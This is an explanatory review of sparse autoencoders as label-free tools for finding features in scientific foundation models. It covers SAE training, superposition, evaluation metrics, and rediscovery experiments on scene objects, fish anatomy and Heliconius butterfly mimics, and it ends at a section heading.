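# Sparse autoencoders as label-free tools for discovery in scientific foundation models

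## Foundation models, sparse autoencoders and testing by rediscovery

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. It learns these features from unlabelled data. Much recent work with SAEs has aimed to interpret language models, and researchers have since applied them to models of proteins, DNA, gene expression, microscope images, photographs of organisms and galaxies. They hope that a model which predicts its data well has learned regularities that nobody has described, and that an SAE will separate these so that a specialist can examine them one at a time.

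Papers in this area use "discovery" for results of quite different strength. A feature may match something specialists already knew, it may suggest a candidate that nobody had named, or later evidence may show that such a candidate is real. To tell which of these an experiment supports, readers need to know how an SAE works and what a score against existing labels can prove.

### Foundation models and what their activations hold

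A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to 2021 and describes a common training method called self-supervised learning, in which the network predicts a hidden part of each example from the rest and is adjusted according to its error, over millions of examples. For ESM2, a widely used protein model, the hidden parts are amino acids. The hidden parts serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data. This suits biology, where there are hundreds of millions of unlabelled sequences but few validated labels, such as whether a variant causes disease. Astronomy is in the same position. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will catalogue tens of billions of sources (Zhao and Ting, 2026, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*), but trustworthy labels exist for only a small and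 often biased fraction of what modern surveys record.

Users of a foundation model reuse its activations on new tasks. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes internally for one piece of input, such as an amino acid or a patch of an image. Much of the literature calls it a "representation" or "embedding". Zhao and Ting call a large network with self-supervised training a foundation model only if its activations stay useful on new tasks with few labels or none, and they find clear demonstrations of this comparatively rare in astronomy.

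Activations can hold information beyond the training task because that information helps the network perform the task. For example, a network can predict a hidden amino acid more easily if it tracks what amino acids have in common and which positions depend on one another. Cai and colleagues report that a protein model's embeddings group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they repel water, even though the model is not explicitly trained on chemistry. The embeddings also contain information about which amino acids touch in the folded protein, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together over evolution.

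*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case with images. The model was trained on 214 million images of organisms to tell species apart. Its embedding space orders Darwin's finches by beak size, although the training used no trait labels. It also separates sexes and life stages within a species, along directions roughly at right angles to the differences between species. The training text did include each organism's place in the taxonomic hierarchy, and Gu, Stevens and colleagues attribute the finch ordering to the ecological information that taxonomy carries. Taxonomic labels don't include sex or life stage, so those separations are better evidence that a network can represent structure it was not trained to represent.

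Good prediction does not guarantee such structure. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict gravitational force, but its predictions followed a nonsensical law that differed between slices of the data. This test measures how the network adapts to a new task, so the activations may still contain the correct forces, unused. Even so, the result is a warning that an SAE, which can find only what the activations contain, may find useful correlations with no mechanism behind them. Cai and colleagues similarly say a model that predicts which amino acids touch in a protein has no representation of the forces that fold the chain.

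### Superposition

The individual coordinates of the activation, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions. The small networks they trained did this.

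*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel. If each occurs independently in one input out of 20, both occur together in one out of 400, and a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 95% of the variance of each concept. A linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are. Sharing a number this way therefore depends on sparsity and a nonlinear readout, both of which an SAE has.

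Superposition remains a hypothesis for large trained networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Neurons with mixed responses do not prove superposition, because they can occur without it. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perfectly separate directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both, even though the directions still do not overlap.

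### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The SAE has $n$ features, usually far more than $d$. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, use 16,384 features for image-patch activations of 1,024 numbers. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns the activation into a list of feature strengths $z$:

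$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the activation matches one pattern, the biases $b$ shift the result, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

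$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The average number of active features per input, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. Beattie and colleagues also rescale every direction to length 1 at each training step. Without a constraint like this, training could reduce the second term simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

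A small example shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary (the full set of features) contains only the coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilding the activation (1.2, 1.6) takes two features, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6. If it also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature of strength 2 is enough, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the sum of the strengths falls from 2.8 to 2, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.28 to 0.20. Over a whole dataset, adding a direction to the dictionary can reduce the loss substantially if many activations lie along it. A direction that helps with only a handful reduces the loss very little, so the autoencoder may not learn features for rare phenomena.

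The three directions in this example must overlap because they share only two dimensions. If the encoder simply measured the activation along each direction, with no biases, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. These are all positive, so all three features would fire and the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer. To avoid this, a ReLU SAE has to learn encoder weights and biases that silence the redundant features.

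Gao and colleagues use a blunter instrument, the TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

With $k = 1$, the example comes out exactly right. The loss no longer needs a penalty term, since $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. This also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. In their experiments on language models, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity. TopK does not eliminate interference, however. Adding one unit of (1, 0) to the activation above raises the measurement along (0.6, 0.8) from 2 to 2.6, although the strength of that feature has not changed.

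A practical problem with large dictionaries is that many features can stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features did so in some runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used countermeasures and had 16 million features.

A subtler problem is that general features can develop exceptions as an SAE gets larger. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model. In an SAE with 300 features, one fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had taken over that case. The loss is lower when only the Lily feature fires than when both do.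 Researchers call this absorption, and they call the complete break-up of a general feature into specific ones splitting. A scientist who uses a feature with such exceptions to measure a trait can miss cases without noticing.

Their remedy, named after Russian nesting dolls, is to require that the beginning of the list can do the job alone. In the version that Beattie and colleagues use, the loss is

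$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{0:m}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $\hat{x}_{0:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, $S$ is the sparsity measure, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of ten cut-off points drawn at random at each training step. The earliest features count in almost every term of the sum, so they have to be broadly useful, and later ones can specialise. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption, at the price of slightly worse reconstruction. The two modifications combine: a Matryoshka TopK SAE uses the sum above and lets $k$ replace the penalty.

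### Confirmation and open-ended search

Most established methods for looking inside a network require a target. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can test whether an image model encodes eyes, but only if someone has thought of eyes and labelled some. Concept vectors need a set of examples of the concept. Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that drove a particular prediction, so they need a prediction to explain and work on one input at a time. Beattie and colleagues group such methods under confirmation and contrast them with open-ended search, which finds candidates relevant to a scientific question before anyone has specified them. An SAE suits open-ended search because it produces a fixed catalogue of features, each with a strength for every input, so a researcher can sort the inputs by a feature's strength and look at the top ones.

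Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a similar contrast to argue for how SAEs should be used. SAEs have performed worse than simple baselines at detecting named concepts and at steering language models towards them. The authors observe that in both tasks somebody specifies the concept in advance, such as "mentions dogs". They argue that SAEs do worse at detection because they only approximate the activation, so their features carry less information than the activation itself. A researcher who has labels therefore does better to train a classifier on the original activation. However, an SAE can list concepts that nobody specified, which the classifier cannot do, and the list is short enough to search and varied enough to make the search worthwhile.

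In one of their two main examples, they look for concepts in news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They train an SAE on text embeddings, select the features that predict engagement, and use a language model to describe each one. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or direct prompting of a language model.

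A feature that misses half the cases of a concept makes a poor detector, but those misses do less harm in a search. Once the researcher has put the concept into words, they can annotate the data for it directly and test the hypothesis on those annotations, without using the activations.

This is persuasive for headlines, and it carries over to natural science with two reservations. First, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, and the finding would be that it predicts clicks. Finding a wing mark or a protein motif that no one has described is harder. Second, the results are harder to check. A language model can annotate any number of headlines for "expresses surprise", but marking an unnamed trait on thousands of specimens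 takes an expert, and testing a claim about what a protein does takes a laboratory. Peng and colleagues do count biological models among the promising uses. They also concede that a reader who thinks the important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts need not conclude that SAEs deserve more attention.

### Why studies test recovery of known things

Existing labels cannot be used to check a new finding, because none of them describe it. For example, a feature that fires on a patch of wing matching no catalogued trait would score as badly against the catalogue as one that fires on dust.

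Beattie and colleagues test rediscovery. They train an SAE without labels for a known concept, such as a fish's dorsal fin, and then check whether any of its features picks out dorsal fins. If the method can recover known concepts without labels, it is a promising way to find structure where no labels exist. The researchers state explicitly that this test validates the method and that finding something previously unknown remains future work.

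Inferring that a sparse autoencoder can find undescribed traits because it recovers dorsal fins assumes that those traits share whatever makes known ones easy to recover. This assumption is shaky because specialists tend to name conspicuous things first, so the traits that remain may be smaller, rarer or fainter. Beattie and colleagues found that fish parts covering few image patches were harder to recover, so small undescribed traits may be harder to recover too.

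It also assumes that the existing categories are the right ones to look for. Gao and colleagues, who score SAEs by whether a single feature predicts a labelled concept, warn that the measure "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". A low score may mean that a feature is meaningless, or that it tracks something real that the annotators left out. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, had this problem with Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together and how tightly they bind. Most of the ten features that contributed most to predicting the model's binding estimates fired on the small molecules. The researchers could not match these features to concepts because so few annotations exist for small molecules.

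To score recovery, the experimenter takes one labelled concept, tests all 16,384 features against it and keeps the best match. Someone looking for an unknown trait has the same list of features but no label to search it with. A good rediscovery score therefore shows that the right feature exists in the dictionary, but not that someone browsing the dictionary would have noticed it. To show that, a study also needs a rule that ranks interesting features near the top.

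Recovering a known feature also doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "the activation encodes it" up to an account of the network's computation that predicts behaviour the account was not fitted to. Matching a label supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. That can be enough for finding a mark on a butterfly's wing, which is in the photograph whether or not the network uses it, but not for explaining why a model predicts tight binding.

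### Scores

The same few measures recur throughout this literature. Suppose ten image patches, four of which show an eye, are sorted by how strongly a feature fires. The eye patches rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th, and the feature counts as "on" for the top five.

- Precision is the share of "on" patches that do show an eye: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of eyes that the feature catches: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
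- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low: here 0.67.
- Average precision (AP) needs no cut-off. Go down the sorted list, note the precision on reaching each eye, and take the average: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.81.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen eye patch outranks a randomly chosen other patch: 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 0.79.

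AP and AUROC can differ widely when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patches show eyes, and they rank 91st to 100th. Each eye outranks about 99% of the other patches, so AUROC is 0.99. But a biologist reading from the top of the list sees 90 wrong patches before the first eye, and AP is about 0.06. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence, while for AP it is roughly the share of positives, so an AP of 0.3 can be excellent for a rare concept but poor for a common one.

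When descriptions of features are scored on recall but not precision, vague ones can score too high. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave a high score to the description "fires on the word stop", which covers all of those cases, even though the feature does not fire on most other uses of the word.

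F1 also depends on conventions such as how recall is counted. Migliorini and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, try cut-offs in steps of 0.1 and choose the best feature on validation data. They then count the concepts that reach an F1 of 0.5 on test data. For one of their SAEs, 29.1% of concepts passed when recall was counted per token, the unit the model reads, and 53.2% passed when it was counted per protein complex.

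### Where labels enter

"Label-free" means that the SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers can still use labels at other stages, and whether they can claim a discovery depends on which stages those are.

Labels may influence the results before the SAE is trained. DINOv3, the image model that Beattie and colleagues mainly use, learned from images by self-supervision, whereas BioCLIP 2 learned from species names and the taxonomy above them, so a BioCLIP 2 feature that separates two beetle families would not be very surprising. Labels can also influence the choice of SAE. Beattie and colleagues trained many SAEs with different settings, kept the one whose features best predicted the labelled concepts on the training split, and reported its scores on separate validation images. They did not use the labels to train the SAE's weights, and the separate images guard against overfitting.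 But a researcher in a field with no labels could not choose an SAE this way, and should probably expect somewhat worse results than the published scores.

Labels can also be used to rank features. To find features that distinguish two look-alike butterfly species, Beattie and colleagues needed to know which species each photograph showed, but nobody had to mark the traits that tell them apart. Using coarse labels to search for finer distinctions reduces annotation work, but the search finds differences between groups that somebody had already defined.

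Existing knowledge enters least noticeably when features are named. A feature is a direction with a set of strongly activating examples, and a person or a language model has to say what the examples share. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, separate three questions that others routinely conflate: whether the examples are coherent, whether anyone can describe the pattern, and whether the description predicts anything. They automated all three for Boltz-1, a protein structure model, and found that their language-model judge was heavily biased towards features that fire on one kind of amino acid. A simple filter for such features outperformed their more elaborate selection method. A judge like this will miss coherent patterns that have no ready name, which are the ones researchers want for discovery.

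The testing stage uses labels explicitly. A rediscovery experiment compares its results with withheld annotations, so the score is only as reliable as the annotators. A candidate outside every existing label set has to be tested another way, with fresh specimens, an independent measurement or a laboratory experiment.

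## Recovering scene objects and fish anatomy from images

Beattie and colleagues ran their rediscovery test on photographs of everyday scenes and then on museum photographs of fish. The results here come from the revised version of their paper. An earlier version, from November 2025 with Samuel Stevens as first author, compared SAEs with two older methods, k-means and principal component analysis. The revision adds a third, SemiNMF, and an experiment on butterflies. It also adds TopK SAEs, which gave the best results.

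### The scene experiment

Both experiments use the foundation model DINOv3 ViT-L/16, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes an activation of 1,024 numbers for each. The researchers resized every image to give exactly 256 patches while distorting its proportions as little as possible. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on final-layer activations from 100 million patches of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs. They tested the features on ADE20K, a different collection in which annotators have assigned pixels to 151 classes, such as person, road and toilet. They did not use ADE20K's images or labels to train the features.

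For each SAE, the researchers fitted about 2.5 million logistic regressions, one for every pair of feature and class. Each predicts from the feature's strength alone whether a patch shows the class. The feature with the lowest loss represents the class, and the mAP is the mean of these features' average precision (AP) on the validation images over all classes. If every patch has exactly one of the 151 labels, an average class covers 1 patch in 151, so features unrelated to the classes would score about 0.007.

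The paper reports three other measures. Probe R compares the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the one-feature classifier with the loss $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ of a classifier that ignores the feature and always predicts how common the class is:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_\pi}$$

For a class that covers 10% of patches, $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is 0.325. A feature that lowers the loss to 0.18 has an R of 0.45, and an uninformative feature has an R of 0. Purity@k is the share of the k patches where a feature fires most strongly that carry the same label, with k set to 16. Coverage@0.3 is the share of classes whose best feature reaches an AP of at least 0.3.

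Beattie and colleagues compared SAEs with three other ways of breaking up activations without labels. K-means sorts the patches into clusters (16,384 in this study) and describes each patch by the centre of its nearest cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) is the most similar to an SAE. Both rebuild an activation as a sum of directions whose strengths cannot be negative, but SemiNMF does not push most of the strengths to zero.

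In the table, "error" is the reconstruction error on ADE20K divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement over that guess. The list length for SemiNMF is inferred from its L0.

| Method | Length of list | L0 | Error | Probe R | mAP | Purity@16 | Coverage@0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 16,384 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
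| PCA | 256 | 256 | 0.352 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 256 | 0.363 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Plain SAE (ReLU) | 16,384 | 379 | 0.211 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 16,384 | 64 | 0.274 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

The plain SAE more than doubles the mAP of the best older method, and the Matryoshka TopK SAE raises it by about another 70%. The number of classes, out of 151, with a feature that reaches an AP of 0.3 is about 4 for k-means, 12 each for PCA and SemiNMF, 40 for the plain SAE and 87 for the Matryoshka TopK SAE. The 64 classes that the Matryoshka TopK SAE misses are all things people readily name.

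The paper's example images mostly fit these numbers. The best k-means cluster for "person" activates on roads, and the best PCA component for "toilet" matches no obvious concept. The SAE features find both people and toilets and cover the whole object. The exception is SemiNMF, which also finds both, although its mAP is slightly lower than PCA's. The images cover only two classes, so the table is better evidence.

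K-means beats the plain SAE on purity and slightly beats the Matryoshka TopK SAE. Purity measures whether a feature's top examples agree with one another, which matters to a specialist who has to name the feature from those examples. It doesn't measure how well the feature tracks how often or where the thing occurs. For example, a cluster of just sixteen nearly identical patches of toilet seat has perfect purity, even if it misses almost every other toilet patch in the collection.

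### Reconstruction error is a poor guide to concepts

An SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but the SAE that does this best doesn't necessarily have the most meaningful features. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK, trained on the same layer, has a reconstruction error of 0.70 on ADE20K, worse than k-means. With only 6.5 features active per patch, it fails to rebuild most of the variation in the activations. Yet its mAP is 0.319, well above the 0.224 of the plain SAE, whose error is 0.21. Its coverage is also well above the plain SAE's, whether we use the 0.450 in one of the paper's tables or the 0.405 in another.

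The pattern is more extreme across layers and model sizes. Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on six layers each of a small, a base and a large DINOv3. Of the 18 SAEs they report, the one with the lowest reconstruction error (0.133, at layer 9 of the small model) has an mAP of 0.071. The one with the highest error (0.703, at the final layer of the large model) has the highest mAP. Picking the layer with the lowest error would therefore have been a bad choice. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because different layers hold different information and some activations may be easier to reconstruct than others.

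With all 1,024 components, PCA rebuilds every activation perfectly, but so does any other set of 1,024 perpendicular directions, including a random one. Perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence that any single direction has a meaning. A sparsity requirement narrows the choice of directions but does not tie them to concepts that people use. Much of the variation between patches may come from lighting, texture or position in the image, and rebuilding that variation lowers the loss as effectively as rebuilding the difference between a chair and a table.

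Without labels, a researcher can choose among SAEs only by reconstruction error and L0, and neither would have led to the best one in these experiments.

The choice of foundation model mattered more than the choice of SAE. The researchers repeated the Matryoshka TopK procedure on Perception Encoder, an image model trained to match pictures with text. The error on ADE20K was 0.149, lower than for any method in the table, but mAP fell to 0.110 and coverage to 0.092, or about 14 classes. They suggest that self-supervised training like DINOv3's produces activations that are easier to break into sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that the features depend on the model's training objective.

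A different kind of test on fish gave results consistent with this. In *Fish-Vista*, Mehrab, Maruf and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of several models to identify 1,758 fish species. The F1 score was 53.1% with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, compared with 38.2% with BioCLIP and 25.4% with CLIP, which both learned from images paired with text. DINOv2 scored higher than BioCLIP even though only BioCLIP had the advantage of biological training data.

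Still, the explanation rests on a comparison of two models that also differ in patch size and in many other ways. The title of the Perception Encoder paper says that the model's best embeddings are not at the output of the network. If Beattie and colleagues used its final layer, as they did for DINOv3, they may not have tested its best embeddings.

### Whether the longer list explains the advantage

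Scoring each method by its best match for each class favors the SAE, because it has 16,384 features, 64 times as many as PCA's 256 components.

Pure luck accounts for very little of this. Suppose a class has 1,000 patches, and the features are random rankings that have nothing to do with it. The best of 256 such rankings would have an AUROC of about 0.526, and the best of 16,384 about 0.536, against 0.5 for a typical one. (This treats patches as independent. Patches from the same object resemble each other, so the true effect of luck would be somewhat larger.)

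A more serious worry is that directions in DINOv3's activations correlate with the classes even without further training. Almost any direction probably correlates with something visible, and 16,384 directions will sample those correlations more finely than 256, even if training has done nothing to make them meaningful. Scoring 16,384 random directions in the same activations in the same way would test this directly, but the comparison includes no such baseline.

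A longer list alone does not guarantee a high score. An SAE of the same length scored only 0.110 on Perception Encoder, and another scored 0.076 at layer 14 of the large DINOv3, below PCA's 0.093 on its best layer. Length also cannot explain the rise in mAP from 0.224 to 0.389 when only the type of SAE changed and length, model and layer stayed fixed. It is still unknown how much of the gap between PCA and the plain SAE comes from the longer list.

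The k-means result doesn't settle the objection, even though k-means has 16,384 clusters and does worst of all, because having so many clusters lowers its score. Each patch belongs to only one cluster, and with 151 classes there are about 108 clusters per class. A perfectly pure cluster of average size would therefore hold less than 1% of an average class. If patches outside the cluster all count as equal, its AP would be about 0.016, so the actual score of 0.031 is roughly what we would expect from such fragmentation. A few hundred clusters might have done considerably better. SAE features avoid this problem because several can fire on the same patch, so a feature for "furniture" can coexist with one for "chair".

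PCA cannot be extended to 16,384 directions, because activations of 1,024 numbers have at most 1,024 perpendicular directions. This arguably counts in the SAE's favour, since SAEs are designed to learn more directions than dimensions. SemiNMF can also do this, and a SemiNMF with 16,384 directions would be the most informative missing comparison because it would differ from the SAE mainly in lacking a push towards sparsity and a trained encoder.

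The differences in L0 matter less. The plain SAE uses 379 features per patch against 256 for PCA, but the Matryoshka TopK SAE does better with 64, and the Matryoshka SAE without TopK beats PCA with 6.5. PCA uses all 256 of its components on every patch, whereas 379 is only about 2% of the plain SAE's features.

Beattie and colleagues also tuned the SAEs more than the baselines. They chose the SAEs from a grid of learning rates and sparsity penalties, but tried only six sizes of PCA and one size of k-means. The extra tuning probably widens the gap a little, but it seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in mAP between PCA and the Matryoshka TopK SAE.

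### Fish anatomy

Everyday objects are an easy target in one respect, because image models have seen many of them. Fish anatomy is closer to what a biologist would want. Beattie and colleagues trained new Matryoshka TopK SAEs on 56,300 photographs from the Fish-Vista collection, again using DINOv3, and tested them on 4,600 separate photographs in which biologists had outlined the body parts. The SAE they report has 16 active features per patch.

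The mAP was 0.543 and coverage was 0.7, meaning that seven of the ten classes had a feature with an AP of at least 0.3. The successful examples include features for the head, the dorsal fin and the eye. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image model, and neither it nor the SAE had labels for fish parts, so this is a successful rediscovery of fish anatomy.

Beattie and colleagues describe ten annotated body parts, but Mehrab and colleagues list nine: head, eye, barbel, and the dorsal, caudal, pectoral, pelvic, anal and adipose fins. The tenth is probably the background, which the Fish-Vista results list as a separate class. The background should be easy to find, because Mehrab and colleagues cropped each photograph to the fish and made the rest plain white. If the SAE recovered the background almost perfectly, the nine real parts would average about 0.49, and six of them would pass the threshold.

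The higher mAP does not show that fish parts are easier to recover than scene objects. With ten classes instead of ADE20K's 151, an average class covers far more of the patches, which raises the score expected by chance. The researchers report no k-means or PCA results for the same fish, so it is unclear how much of the 0.543 an older method would have reached. Purity fell from 0.788 to 0.501, possibly because an eye or a small fin fills only a patch or two, so a feature that fires one patch to the side lands on a different label.

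The photographs are also unusually clean. Each shows a single whole fish, with no weeds or water around it. Mehrab and colleagues kept the backgrounds clear to stop models from using them to guess traits. However, the experiment therefore gives little indication of how well the method would find anatomy in photographs taken in the wild.

### Why rare parts are hardest to recover

Across the ten classes, Beattie and colleagues found that parts occurring in more patches had a higher AP. Mehrab and colleagues report that every fish in the collection has a visible head, which covers 7% of the image on average. Only 10.7% have an adipose fin, a small fleshy fin behind the dorsal fin, and it covers 0.38% of the image, or about one patch out of 256. Head patches are thus about 170 times as common as adipose-fin patches. Barbels, the whiskers near the mouths of some fish, appear in 7.6% of images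 and cover 0.42% of the image.

Training favours common parts. Each patch contributes equally to the reconstruction error, so a head feature has about 170 times as many opportunities to reduce it. Only 16 features are allowed per patch, so a feature for a rare part also competes with features for whatever else the patch contains, such as skin, an edge or plain background. The Matryoshka loss probably adds to this bias because it leaves less frequent features until late in the list, as the Alignment Forum post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* points out.

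Part of the link between prevalence and AP comes from how AP is calculated, though. Suppose a head feature and an adipose fin feature each fire on 80% of the patches that show their part and on 1% of all other patches. Heads would make up 86% of the patches where the head feature fires. Adipose fins occupy only about 1 patch in 2,500, so they would make up just 3% of the patches where the fin feature fires. Scoring each part by AUROC as well would separate this effect from differences in feature quality.

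The scores for rare parts are also uncertain. The 4,600 test photographs match Fish-Vista's 4,312 training and 316 validation images with outlined parts. If the reported scores come from the 316 validation images, the AP for the adipose fin depends on about 34 fish and for barbels on about 24.

Some parts are hard to find even with labels. Mehrab and colleagues trained seven standard segmentation models on the outlined parts and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The best IoU was 86% for heads, 70% for adipose fins and only 27% for barbels, and one model missed barbels completely. The models often mistook barbels for part of the head, and adipose fins for background or the dorsal fin. Barbels are therefore hard for almost any method, and an SAE's failure to isolate them would not count heavily against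 it. Failure to isolate adipose fins would count more, because the 70% IoU shows that the photographs contain enough information to find them.

This matters for discovery because rare traits are often the interesting ones. Mehrab and colleagues point out that eyes are uninformative because almost all fish have them, whereas an adipose fin has more scientific value because only some species have one. An undescribed trait is more likely to be rare, like the adipose fin, than shared by nearly all fish, like the head.

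A small trait is easier to recover when every specimen has it. The eye covers only 0.7% of the image, about two patches, yet it is one of the paper's successful examples. A trait confined to a few species is much harder to recover, especially because most species in the collection have few photographs. The SAE was almost certainly trained on the set of 56,360 photographs that Mehrab and colleagues prepared for species classification. The set covers 1,758 species, but 20 of them account for 45% of the images, while 1,342 have about six photographs each. A mark one patch wide that was unique to one of those 1,342 species would appear in roughly six patches out of 14 million, so giving it a feature would barely reduce the SAE's training loss.

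Beattie and colleagues suggest more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms that learn rare structure more efficiently. More photographs of the 20 most common species would help very little. Researchers cannot sample for a trait they do not know about, but they can choose equal numbers of photographs from each species or genus, which requires only the names that museums already record. Closer crops would also help, by spreading a small structure over more patches.

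## Ranking features to find butterfly and insect traits

A specialist who spent one minute on each feature would need 273 hours to review a dictionary of 16,384. Without a label for the trait they are looking for, they need another way to decide which features to look at first.

Beattie and colleagues rank features by how well they separate two groups of photographs, which takes only a group name for each photograph.

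They tested this on *Heliconius* butterflies, which carry defensive chemicals and have bright wing patterns that warn birds off. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have come to share their patterns, so a bird that learns to avoid one also avoids the other. The patterns differ from place to place, and a local subspecies of *H. erato* can look almost identical to its *H. melpomene* neighbour. However, *The perceptual and spatial architecture of Müllerian mimicry in Heliconius Butterflies* (Lawrence, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 subspecies and found that similarity varies continuously even among butterflies that share a pattern. Biologists have spent decades identifying small differences between the mimics, so a ranking can be tested against known answers.

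Ordinary photographs contain enough information to tell mimic butterfly subspecies apart. *Using Deep Learning to Quantify Phenotypic Similarities in Mimic Butterfly Species* (Ramirez, Lawrence and colleagues) trained a classifier on 3,822 photographs of 20 subspecies, which form ten mimic pairs. It named the right subspecies 96.3% of the time, but its accuracy averaged over subspecies was 83.8%, which suggests that it did worse on those with few photographs. A classifier like this shows that subspecies differ, but it does not list the separate traits.

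### The selectivity score

Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on activations from layers 22 and 24 of the 24-layer DINOv3, using 24,800 *Heliconius* photographs. Each photograph gave 384 patches. Training used no subspecies names. The researchers then ranked the features for three mimic pairs, using only photographs of the upper side of the wings.

First they reduced each feature to one number per photograph, its maximum strength on any patch. This suits small marks, because even a mark one patch wide counts in full wherever it lies. But the maximum doesn't measure the size of a mark, and it reflects position only if the feature itself responds to a colour in a particular place. A single stray patch can also give a photograph a high value.

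Let the two subspecies have $n_1$ and $n_2$ photographs. Sort all of them together from weakest to strongest, and let $T$ be the sum of the ranks of the second subspecies. The Mann-Whitney statistic is

$$U = n_1 n_2 + \frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2} - T$$

and the selectivity of the feature is

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Suppose a feature has maximum strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on four photographs of *H. erato*, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three of *H. melpomene*. The *H. melpomene* photographs rank 1st, 3rd and 4th from the bottom, so $T = 8$ and $U = 12 + 6 - 8 = 10$. This means the *H. erato* photograph has the higher value in 10 of the 12 pairs. Dividing 10 by 12 gives an AUROC of 0.83, so the selectivity is 0.67. A feature that favoured *H. melpomene* equally strongly would get the same score, because selectivity uses an absolute value. A score of 0 means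 no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

### Known traits among the top five

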